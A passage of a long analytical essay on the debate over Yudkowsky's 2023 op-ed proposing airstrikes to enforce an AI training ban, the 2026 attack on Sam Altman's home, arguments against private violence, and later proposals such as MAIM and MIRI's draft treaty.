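Some readers in 2023 worried less about how governments might use the enforcement passage than about whether it might lead a frightened individual to violence. The worry can be that the passage asks people to attack AI companies, that anyone who believes AI will kill everyone ought to attack them, or that alarming talk makes attacks more likely whatever the speaker intends. People arguing about the op-ed have often treated these accusations as one, though the evidence for them is very different.

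### The warnings of 2023

One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* predicted that pushing such an extreme account of the danger would lead to terrorism against GPU clusters or people working on AI. The commenter added that fearmongering on this scale looked "absolutely insane" to anyone who thought doom unlikely.

Daniel Eth thought the prediction was overconfident. He accepted that such talk probably made people in the AI industry somewhat less safe, but he didn't want that worry to constrain public policy. He pointed out that some left-wing rhetoric presumably makes rich people a little less safe too, and he didn't consider that a good reason to silence the left. This is a good argument against treating the whole subject as off limits. It is less useful for deciding how to word an argument, because a socialist can argue for higher taxes without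 calling rich people murderers.

David Mathers warned against naive utilitarianism, which means acting on a quick calculation however crazy the act sounds. He was writing about strikes by governments, but his warning also applies to private violence. Someone who reasoned this way and believed that a few engineers were about to kill eight billion people could talk himself into murder.

Rob Bensinger added that supporting the treaty did not mean "open season on terrible naively consequentialist ideas" that sounded equally extreme. He referred readers to an April 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and that no such act would save it. Yudkowsky made much the same argument at greater length four years later, after an attack.

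### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) names the suspect as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. Federal prosecutors allege that he came to the city to kill Altman, and that after the attack he went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he would burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

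Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, report from court documents that the suspect wrote of "our impending extinction". Police say they found him with incendiary devices, kerosene, a lighter and a document under his name. Prosecutors say that in the first part of the document, "Your Last Warning", he argued against AI, urged others to kill the heads of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. He also allegedly admitted trying to kill Altman.

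According to Fox 11's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged*, he had been active two years earlier on the Discord chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Liron Shapira, a PauseAI member who hosts a debate show about AI risk, said the man had posted about 30 messages there. Shapira recalled that some hinted at drastic action and that other members firmly rejected this, though he said he didn't remember the exact words.

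PauseAI condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the six-month pause letter in 2023. Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026) quotes PauseAI as saying that violence against anyone is "antithetical to everything we stand for", and says the group banned Moreno-Gama from its server once it heard the news. According to Shapira, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was among those who treated his membership as revealing. But thirty messages on a server he belonged to only briefly are very weak evidence of what PauseAI teaches.

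San Francisco's district attorney charged a Texas man with the attempted murder of Sam Altman, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). He also faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. Federal prosecutors said they would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed he meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

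He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had already called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that she blamed a mental health crisis and said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI.

In June, Maxwell reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) that police were looking for a woman who had called the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. In July, Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not then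 seeking it. A judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a moving car outside Altman's house. Police arrested two other people for the shooting, on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's San Francisco*. IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed a connection with Moreno-Gama. So although people have often spoken of the two incidents together, the shooting is no evidence about what alarm over AI leads people to do.

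No public evidence links the firebombing to the op-ed either. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention it, and neither do the lines that news organisations have quoted from the document. Moreno-Gama was 16 or 17 when TIME published the op-ed. He may well have read it since, as many people who worry about AI have, and a trial could reveal more of what he wrote. But so far the evidence shows only that he shared Yudkowsky's fear of extinction, which he could have got from many other people.

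### What the wording asks for

Within days of the attack, Shapira invited anyone who thought people like him had called for violence to argue about it on his show. John Alioto and Steven Balik accepted.

Alioto argued that Yudkowsky's words were violent rhetoric that had helped create the conditions for the attack. But he also told Shapira that it "makes no sense" to blame people for crimes they disavowed and had no part in, and that he had come to understand Shapira's position. He wanted people who fear AI to follow the astronomer Carl Sagan's example and win by argument. He and Shapira also debated whether Yudkowsky should have written "strong deterrent" instead of "airstrikes".

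The phrase "strong deterrent" would have caused less outrage than the call for airstrikes, but it probably wouldn't have made a private attack any less likely. Only a state can carry out an airstrike, and the enforcement passage doesn't mention executives or their homes.

Balik, an activist short seller and data engineer, said that Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing stuff" and called him an "esoterrorist". Shapira objected that this label was inflammatory too. Balik replied that anyone who mentions airstrikes can expect it, though he also thought Yudkowsky was mostly full of hot air. His opening statement spent more time on the AI companies, complaining that they and Yudkowsky's institute had confused the public with esoteric talk while ordinary people watched enormous sums go into AI and felt left out. He wanted the companies to explain plainly what they were doing and how it would benefit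 people. By his account, many people would be angry at AI companies even if TIME had never run the article.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which Yudkowsky published on 13 April 2026, three days after the attack, responds to the "bombing" paraphrase. He complained that some opponents had invented the quotation "bombing datacenters" and then, when challenged, claimed the difference was not important. "If it is worth it to you to lie about, it must be important," he replied. He said he had meant state force to protect a working ban, and "absolutely not some guy with a truck bomb".

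He is right that nobody should put those words in quotation marks, and the difference matters to the charge of incitement. A reader who isn't told about the governments and the treaty can't tell whether the words refer to a military policy or a truck bomb. But an airstrike is a bombing, so a critic who says Yudkowsky wanted governments to bomb data centers that defied a ban isn't lying. An unstable person is much more likely to come across the two-word version than the op-ed, and critics who keep repeating that version are spreading something closer to incitement than the op-ed is.

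Under American law, the op-ed doesn't come close to incitement. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, courts have asked whether a speaker intended to cause lawless action right away and was likely to succeed. Yudkowsky addressed governments about a treaty that nobody had drafted. By contrast, the document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama contained names of individuals, addresses and a call for others to join in.

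### Whether belief in doom implies violence

Some critics focus on the belief behind the passage more than its wording. They think that anyone who really believed AI was about to kill everyone would resort to violence, so people who say they believe it must be either insincere or dangerous. Some conclude that the belief must be wrong. Yudkowsky called that inference "deranged" in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, because whether AI will kill people doesn't depend on what someone might do after hearing that it will.

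Most of the essay is about why private violence would not help. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google's founders ended its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, that company's rivals would buy its chips. If the person about to make the next discovery died in an accident, somebody else would make it a few months later. Shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of people.

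Yudkowsky compared private violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer. Whether the parent is 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis doesn't matter, because killing puppies does not cure cancer. The formula for airstrikes gives the same answer, because no probability of doom can justify an act that does not reduce the risk. If attacks turn the public against the people seeking a treaty, an attack looks worse the more certain someone is of doom.

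He also drew a parallel with 1945, when many people feared that nuclear weapons would spread to every country and that one country would eventually use them. They worked for years on international agreements. They didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity, and such attacks would not have solved the problem.

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, had been asking on social media why people who believed in doom were not acting violently. Yudkowsky told his young readers that accelerationists taunted them this way because they expected violence to damage the movement for a ban. That may be true of some, though others were probably just accusing believers of insincerity.

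One of his readers thought he was too dismissive of local efforts, since closing even one leading laboratory might gain months in which to pass laws or make progress on alignment. The reader meant lawful efforts, but if months are valuable, the claim that stopping one company changes nothing can't be quite true. Another commenter distinguished the claim that violence does no good from the claim that it does less good than peaceful action, and worried that anyone drawn to violence would dismiss the first claim as mere persuasion. The second is easier to defend. Someone replied to the first reader that political violence makes it harder to build the coalition that a worldwide ban would need, while some local efforts make it easier.

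The puppy analogy also drew criticism. A person who attacks Altman presumably thinks he helps cause the danger from AI, whereas nobody thinks puppies cause cancer. One commenter suggested comparing the attacker to an anti-cancer campaigner who bombs nuclear power plants. Another thought an attacker might hope to frighten other executives or to show how sincerely he believed. The wish to show sincerity fits a line from the document, quoted by The Advocate, in which the writer says he must "lead by example" if he is going to tell others to kill. Yudkowsky's point that violence loses the movement public sympathy is a reply to someone who wants to frighten or recruit others, but his point that companies replace their leaders is not.

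For that he relied on statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with functioning police, but several readers asked what the statistics were. One, who had reviewed the research on protests a few months earlier, was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. Part of the evidence was a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of laboratory experiments, in which nonviolent protest raised support for a cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while violence had no significant effect.

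Critics answered that hardly anyone wants to publish a paper showing that violent protest works, and that successful violent groups can frighten people out of calling them violent. The evidence is also mixed, because violent tactics slightly helped the moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments on radical flanks. Neither set of experiments tested anything like an attempted killing. Yudkowsky's "say the numbers" is more confident than this research allows, but there is no reason in the research to expect that attacking executives would help.

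One reader asked what people should do if the industry's money kept the law from ever being used against it. Someone replied that governments treat AI as a military priority, so a violent movement would have to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces, which is much harder than winning a vote. Other readers were unhappy with Yudkowsky's contrast between lawful force and private violence. One pointed out that in the English Civil War, Parliament claimed to be defending the law against the king. Another, who lives in Russia, wrote that the laws there are designed so that no one can avoid breaking them.

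The most awkward objection was that Yudkowsky spent so long explaining that terrorism wouldn't work. People on Twitter asked whether he would therefore approve of it if it did. He said no and linked to a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which argues that humans tend to invent noble reasons for harmful acts, so a person who concludes that a murder would do good should distrust the conclusion and keep to the rule against murder. Mathers made a similar point about naive utilitarianism.

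One commenter liked the essay on law but thought that long arguments about effectiveness frighten ordinary people, because a speaker who won't simply say that terrorism is wrong sounds as though he might change his mind. Others in the safety community did say that trying to murder Altman was evil, but doubted that this would persuade anyone already considering terrorism. Both arguments are needed. The practical one might reach a person who has stopped caring about ordinary morality, but only the rule against murder also excludes attacks that someone believes would work.

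Belief in doom does not by itself imply support for private violence. A person must also believe that the violence would reduce the danger and that no moral rule forbids it, and Yudkowsky rejects both of these beliefs.

### Alarm and rare violence

A message can move a person to violence without recommending it. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and become more willing to take or support extreme action. She cites Theodore Kaczynski, who mailed bombs for nearly twenty years because he thought modern technology would end in disaster, and the Zizians, a small group that came out of the rationalist community and has been linked to six deaths. Islamic State and white supremacists who hope to speed up society's collapse have also used apocalyptic visions to justify killing. Abrams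 also reports that before the attack on Altman's home, Moreno-Gama had told journalists making a podcast that AI would probably cause human extinction.

Abrams doesn't discuss the op-ed, and most of the rhetoric she objects to comes from people who run or fund technology companies. She quotes Altman telling senators that AI could "go quite wrong" and Elon Musk calling it a fundamental risk to civilisation. She wants such leaders to be open about risks but avoid "doomerism", and to back their warnings with careful development. After the attack, Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

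Her examples all come from movements that turned violent, so they can't show how often apocalyptic belief leads to violence. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost none of those roughly 100 million adults attack anyone. But a small effect on a very rare event can still matter. If one in 100 million believers attacked someone in a given year, and more frightening language doubled that rate, almost every believer would remain peaceful, but there would be two attacks a year instead of one.

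The case against Moreno-Gama is some evidence for Abrams's view. In 2023 the forum commenter predicted attacks on people in AI, and prosecutors now allege that a man who feared extinction carried one out. If his lawyer is right that he was psychotic, illness may explain why he acted, though the public argument about AI still helps explain his choice of target. But one case can't show how much the language contributed, or whether a calmer warning about extinction would have affected him differently.

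Accusations against AI developers may be more dangerous than talk of airstrikes. In the 2023 discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, the commenter TeddyW refused to believe that many engineers expected AI to kill everyone and built it anyway, and called any who did "thoroughly depraved". Linch doubted that it was useful to think of such people as evil, and wanted them to be able to talk honestly about their reasons. Nick Laing thought they were flawed people with families to feed, who justified their work to themselves as oil and tobacco employees do. Someone who sees engineers this way can still want a strict ban on their work, but has less reason to hate them.

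Yudkowsky thinks society is right to penalise factions that seem to gain from violence, because otherwise their leaders could send assassins and then disown them. But he argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that leaders who ask their followers to be peaceful have done about as much as anyone can reasonably expect, given how many people in any population are mentally ill. If one violent person could stop others from discussing a danger to everyone, that person would have far too much power over them.

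This is a strong defence of warning people about extinction, and Abrams's advice to rely on facts instead of fear doesn't really answer it, because Yudkowsky thinks the facts are frightening. But it is weaker as a defence of the op-ed TIME printed, because Yudkowsky could have added a sentence ruling out private attacks without softening his warning or his proposed treaty. He ruled them out the next day, but on Twitter, where many of TIME's readers would never have seen it.

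## How later proposals to enforce limits by force were received

"Superintelligence Strategy", a paper published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also described attacks on data centers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The paper seems to have caused much less of a scandal in the safety community than Yudkowsky's op-ed had. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that TIME ran an op-ed summarising it. The milder reaction suggests that people in 2023 were not objecting only to the idea of bombing data centers.

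### Deterrence without a treaty

The paper argues that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could dominate the others, and that rivals wouldn't wait for this to happen. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) summarised the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, capable countries would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed about to endanger their survival.

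"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a country that tries to dominate the others with AI expects to lose its AI project.

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American company is about to let AI systems improve themselves with little human supervision. China could start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the company's computers over the internet, or attack a nearby power plant. It could later fire missiles at the data center, and after that threaten targets unrelated to AI. American leaders who expected these responses would have less reason to start the project, and Chinese leaders would face the same threat from the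 United States.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that physical strikes were "likely unnecessary", but they wanted governments to tell each other in advance what the steps would be. Yudkowsky had wanted the same openness from his allies. Otherwise the two plans have little in common:

| | The op-ed (2023) | "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Governments that have agreed to halt large training runs | Any rival power, above all the United States or China |
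| Under what authority | An international ban, which the target may never have joined | Each government's own view of its security |
| What triggers the attack | A country outside the agreement builds a GPU cluster | A country tries to dominate the others with AI |
| What comes before it | An intelligence report | Spying, secret sabotage and open cyberattacks |

In some ways MAIM, the later plan, is more alarming than Yudkowsky's. His defenders had distinguished lawful force from other violence, but MAIM involves no treaty or public rule, and its first steps are secret. The countries most likely to attack each other also have large nuclear arsenals. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that if sabotage failed, states might climb "existing escalation ladders", which between nuclear powers could end in nuclear war.

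But governments don't have to believe that AI may kill everyone to support the plan. One LessWrong commenter considered this a big selling point, because a government that thought superintelligence was possible would have a reason to act even if it dismissed the problem of controlling it. An American official who found talk of extinction far-fetched could still worry about China building superintelligence first.

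Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wrote about force differently from Yudkowsky. He told governments to be willing to strike, while they mostly predicted what governments would do. The LessWrong moderator who promoted *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a 2025 post about their paper, was unhappy with this and thought the three kept presenting things they wanted as inevitable, as if to make them come true. Still, it is easier to discuss an airstrike without causing outrage when the writer seems to be forecasting it.

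### Why the subject counted as a gaffe

The same moderator praised the paper's candour, particularly its open discussion of missile strikes on data centers. Dave Kasten, who commented as davekasten and described himself as inside the Washington policy world, was puzzled that this needed praise. He pointed out that national security officials had already said a cyberattack could justify a military response, yet people in AI policy seemed to rule such responses out without thinking about it.

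Someone replied that many people working on extinction risk were very worried about making gaffes. These people tried to work out what was acceptable to say and did little to expand it, because they didn't expect to benefit from honesty. According to this person, many would agree, if pressed, that force was appropriate in some situations involving AI, but they kept quiet to avoid seeming irresponsible.

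Kasten still didn't see the problem. In Washington, he wrote, the gaffe would be to call something a major national security threat and then say the country could never use its military against it. The other commenter replied that people had watched Yudkowsky get mocked and assumed it would happen to them too. Some had even argued that his mention of military force was "one of the worst things that anyone has ever done for AI policy", citing Twitter threads in which opponents made fun of it. The commenter thought this view had some merit, but that the people who held it misunderstood how public communication works.

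This is second-hand, and the commenter didn't say who these people were or how many. But it suggests that two years after the op-ed, some people in AI policy were still angry about it and others avoided the subject because of it.

Kasten's comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks, because a country that bombs a hacking group is responding to harm already done, whereas Yudkowsky's target would be a data center that had not yet trained anything. Another participant made this point to Kasten, quoting the op-ed's line about a country outside the agreement. The same person thought the op-ed and the 2025 paper were otherwise fairly similar, details aside.

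This participant thought the details mattered, though. In their view, Yudkowsky could have written for national security readers, who would have wanted to know how countries would reach an agreement, track the chips and detect cheating. The participant also thought he said too little about what people would lose by giving up more advanced AI, or about what to do as training needed less computing power. (He had mentioned tracking chips and lowering the ceiling on computing power for training, but only in a sentence or two each.) The participant added that most officials don't have time to assess an argument from first principles, so they rely on evidence and expert opinion.

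Besides criticizing the presentation, the participant disagreed with Yudkowsky about the danger. Someone who put the chance of doom at 20%, or even 50%, would see the situation very differently. The participant still thought it was fine that he had written the article, and called it a "hail mary", meaning a desperate attempt.

A commenter in the same exchange said that they and others had originally worried that the op-ed would look bad for "safety as a whole". By 2025, the commenter no longer thought this was such a big issue, because many kinds of people had become concerned about AI and had built reputations with different audiences. Hendrycks could tell an official that he wasn't like Yudkowsky, and each could carry on without the other's permission. The commenter wished people had expected this earlier, and blamed some of effective altruism's troubles on members who treated its reputation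 as common property and wanted a veto over what others said.

This supports the 2023 commenter who expected people to judge each person's credibility separately. However, it is one person's recollection, and a worry that faded by 2025 may have been justified in 2023. The 2023 commenter also said that reputations were still linked because much of the money for AI safety came from one funder, Open Philanthropy, so an organisation that embarrassed the funder could cause problems for the others.

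### Old objections to a new plan

The CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of Hendrycks's own organisation, endorsed the paper, calling its recommendations the "most implementable approach yet" to national security in the age of AI. Independent readers were more critical, but they mostly argued about whether the plan would work. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, for example, broke the argument into three claims and two conclusions to examine it step by step.

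Several LessWrong readers doubted that the threat of sabotage would be as reliable as nuclear retaliation. Nuclear powers hide some of their weapons in submarines, so an attacker knows that it can't destroy them all. A government planning to sabotage an AI project can't be so sure of succeeding, because the project might have excellent computer security or need fewer data centers than outsiders think. One reader expected any country serious about winning to put its cluster deep underground and disconnect it from the internet.

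It would also be hard to know when to attack. The same reader noted that, from outside, a cluster still trying to catch up with ChatGPT might look much like one about to make a dangerous breakthrough. The op-ed's trigger is easier to apply because a large construction site is easier to see than its owner's intentions, but it would also cover many harmless sites.

Another reader thought cyberattacks could disable a data center for days or weeks at most, and that dozens of other large sites could take over its work. If so, the paper's gentler steps won't achieve much, and the threat will depend on missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that Hendrycks and his co-authors treat physical attacks as a last resort, and that deterrence would slow a race to build AI. But it similarly argues that if developers learned to resist hacking and sabotage, countries could threaten each other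 only with ballistic attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

One commenter asked why the superpowers had never used MAIM against nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. A supporter of MAIM could answer that superintelligence would be a much bigger threat than a few Chinese bombs. But Yudkowsky's defenders gave the same reply to nuclear comparisons, and MAIM depends just as much on governments believing that the threat is bigger.

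The paper rejects a worldwide moratorium on AI development as "aspirational, but not a viable plan". A LessWrong user called Mr Beastly found this odd, because the paper accepted a situation that sounded like a "Hot War" as the default while dismissing a peaceful diplomatic alternative. Another commenter summarised the paper's reason, which is that either side could break a moratorium at any time. But each side could also try to break out of MAIM, for instance by hiding a cluster. A third commenter argued that if rivals could set up the inspections that would make MAIM stable, they could probably use them to enforce an agreement and wouldn't need MAIM.

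Critics of the op-ed had also asked whether threats between nuclear powers would work and whether they might start a war. These objections came up again when other people proposed using force, which suggests that many critics in 2023 sincerely objected to the policy and weren't just embarrassed by Yudkowsky.

### The strike becomes a treaty article

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated the call for airstrikes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They proposed banning anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They also wanted governments to be ready to destroy a data center that defied the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war, because they thought a data center could kill more people than nuclear weapons.

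The book's website also has a preliminary treaty text by MIRI's technical governance team, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its introduction says that members of both houses of Congress had asked the team for concrete proposals, and acknowledges that the team members are not policy experts. That November, the team published a longer version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

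The longer draft covers most of what the LessWrong participant had found missing from the op-ed. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could independently check the other's compliance. The coalition would forbid training runs of more than a trillion trillion (10^24) arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Smaller runs above a hundredth of that limit would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would also restrict some research into better training methods.

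Anyone with more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, would have to keep the chips at a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in a small room. By a rough calculation, they would need two to four years to reach the training limit, so the rule leaves a wide margin of safety. Because the threshold is so low, most violators would have too little hardware to justify an airstrike. The coalition would find violators through inspections, whistleblowers and records of chip sales, and local police could seize the hardware.

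Scher and colleagues argue that other countries can't stay out of the coalition. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. They expect nearly every other country to join once it understands the danger, especially if members get security and access to permitted AI. Reluctant countries might face sanctions or visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt their work on superintelligence if it had to.

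MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts a lot of pressure on countries that don't sign. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Members wouldn't have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement. Switzerland, for example, could join without promising to carry out airstrikes, but it couldn't obstruct a member that carried them out.

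MIRI's *Article XII* contains the closest equivalent to the op-ed's airstrike. It authorises "Protective Actions" to stop superintelligence "anywhere on earth", which can include destroying AI hardware by military force, whether or not the country has signed. It also says that self-defence may require acting first. The draft treats these actions as a last resort. They would follow measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency, and members would first use a dispute process meant to avoid unnecessary attacks.

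The proposal sets out what would happen between the intelligence report and the airstrike, which Yudkowsky did not do in 2023. It doesn't solve the legal problem, because a country outside the treaty would almost certainly dispute that the right of self-defence covers a strike on a half-built data center.

Scher and colleagues also don't ask readers to share Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and note that many experts give estimates around that level. They admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, that it might help authoritarian governments, and that there is no political will for it yet.

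In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher asked his audience not to think of the treaty as "a super normal thing". He said that governments had done similar things to some extent, and that he was making the comparison only to answer the idea that regulating AI was completely crazy. Some of the op-ed's defenders in 2023 had made the stronger claim that a treaty backed by airstrikes was nothing unusual.

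### Reactions to the book and the draft

Reviewers in the safety community mostly disputed other parts of the book. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, and the philosopher Will MacAskill concentrated on whether its case for near-certain extinction holds up. This doesn't mean they had come to support airstrikes. If they thought the danger was much smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares claimed, they had little need to discuss a remedy that only made sense for the larger one.

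One forum reader who looked closely at enforcement in the draft treaty thought clear sanctions were extremely important and wanted the text to be more explicit about them. But the reader found the idea that members could regulate non-members "absolutely wild politically", and couldn't see why any superpower would hand its power to an organisation with no way to get it back. The rules for leaving the treaty also seemed "undercooked" to the reader.

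Critics had made the same complaint about the op-ed. MIRI had since added definitions and procedures, but no drafting could resolve the central disagreement over whether outsiders have a right to refuse the limits.

MIRI and Yudkowsky both continued to propose enforcement by force in 2026. In April, Yudkowsky took a softer tone in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he hoped that imposing a law on AI would involve "not much actual use of force", though he kept the threat of a conventional strike. Much of the response was about private violence, so it is a poor guide to what readers thought of the military proposal. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May, still included the provision about outsiders.

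### The idea, the wording or the author

Each of the later proposals differs from the op-ed in more than one way. "Superintelligence Strategy" has more conventional authors, but it gives governments a different reason to attack and doesn't call on them to stop AI development. The draft from MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, keeps his aim but is far longer and more careful. It also appeared after two more years of rapid progress in AI, when warnings about extinction were no longer new.

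The readers were different too. Much of the ridicule in 2023 came from strangers on Twitter, whereas the people who discussed MAIM and the draft treaty mostly took superintelligence seriously already. A calm thread on LessWrong can't show how the public would react to MAIM's missile strikes, and few of them would read Article XII.

The response to MAIM counts against the claim that any mention of bombing data centers discredits a proposal. Policy researchers took MAIM seriously enough to argue over its premises, although it involved strikes between nuclear powers. This was probably due partly to who wrote it. One LessWrong commenter joked about getting to discuss a document with "such an elite origin", and observed that Schmidt had been influential on AI under Biden while Hendrycks advised Elon Musk's company xAI. Officials may listen to Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, on military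 strategy but ignore the same advice from Yudkowsky.

Wording also seems to have mattered, though perhaps less in the way that critics of the op-ed's tone assumed. The LessWrong participant who went through its failings wanted more about the context of the airstrike, such as how countries would reach an agreement and detect cheating, but didn't ask Yudkowsky to leave the airstrike out. Yudkowsky had one day to write the magazine article and little room for such detail, but he could have used some of the space he gave to nuclear war.

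## How the split followed strategic camps

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, described two strategies in the discussion under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. People worried about AI could speed up alignment research and stay friendly with the big AI companies, or they could get governments to slow development everywhere, even if this angered the companies. He thought the op-ed helped the second strategy, which needed a worried public and worried governments. Only governments could limit the total computing power used for training, for example, and he thought they might consider it if more national security officials were concerned.

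If people judged the op-ed by whether it helped their own strategy, their strategic camp should predict what they thought of the call for airstrikes. It predicts this fairly well for people at the extremes, but poorly for people in between.

### The camps in spring 2023

The camp that wanted governments to halt AI development was strongest around MIRI. Its demand was fairly new, since hardly anyone who worried about AI had called for strict regulation before 2022. Some had defended long delays in principle. In an ethical argument about twenty years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had calculated that delaying technology by more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. Yudkowsky, by contrast, was asking governments to act. Henshall reported that Yudkowsky began his public campaign on a cryptocurrency podcast in February 2023. He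 had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but people listened, so he campaigned more.

Some supporters of a halt were open to versions other than Yudkowsky's. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger wrote that almost any proposal that really paused progress towards smarter-than-human AI would be better than doing nothing. One LessWrong user agreed with most of the op-ed but still planned to sign the six-month pause letter. This user also wanted a letter in which companies and governments would promise to stop if enough others did.

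People who relied on alignment research to make AI safe had more reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, which had the models, the chips and many of the researchers. Members of the safety community had also helped to found and fund several of these companies. Some alignment researchers thought a pause could backfire because chips and training methods would keep improving while large training runs were forbidden. When the pause ended, a developer might make a sudden jump in capability, leaving less time to study intermediate systems. They also worried that limits would bind companies with safety teams but miss companies that claimed to be building ordinary software.

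Policy specialists also wanted governments to act, but many preferred to ask for things that officials might accept. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, pointed out that people who oppose new housing seldom say so. They say they support affordable housing or want to protect wildlife, and ask for conditions that are hard to argue with. An AI campaigner could likewise demand safety standards that no company could yet meet, without using the word "ban". Another forum writer complained that movements sometimes pressure scientists to endorse the most extreme policy because it would work in theory. The writer argued that ending capitalism might stop climate change, but climate scientists wouldn't help their cause by all demanding it.

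A fourth group thought extinction unlikely but still took part in the debate. It included titotal, who attacked the policy of threatening nuclear powers, and a LessWrong commenter who put the risk at about 1%. The commenter thought most people would agree that Yudkowsky's proposals were "deranged" at that level of risk, but was reluctantly willing to support restrictions in exchange for far more money for life extension and for raising human intelligence.

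### Organisations and their staff

MIRI's position is the easiest to identify. Yudkowsky worked there, Bensinger defended him within a day, and the institute later included military enforcement in its draft treaty.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the pause letter, had asked for much less than Yudkowsky. Its letter eventually collected more than 30,000 signatures, according to *Max Tegmark*, TIME's profile of the institute's co-founder. The six months had passed without a pause when MIT Technology Review published *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023). FLI also works to prevent nuclear war, so Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with a nuclear exchange ranked two of its own concerns. It doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the airstrike proposal. That isn't evidence of disapproval, since an organisation promoting its own letter may not want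 to comment on someone else's article.

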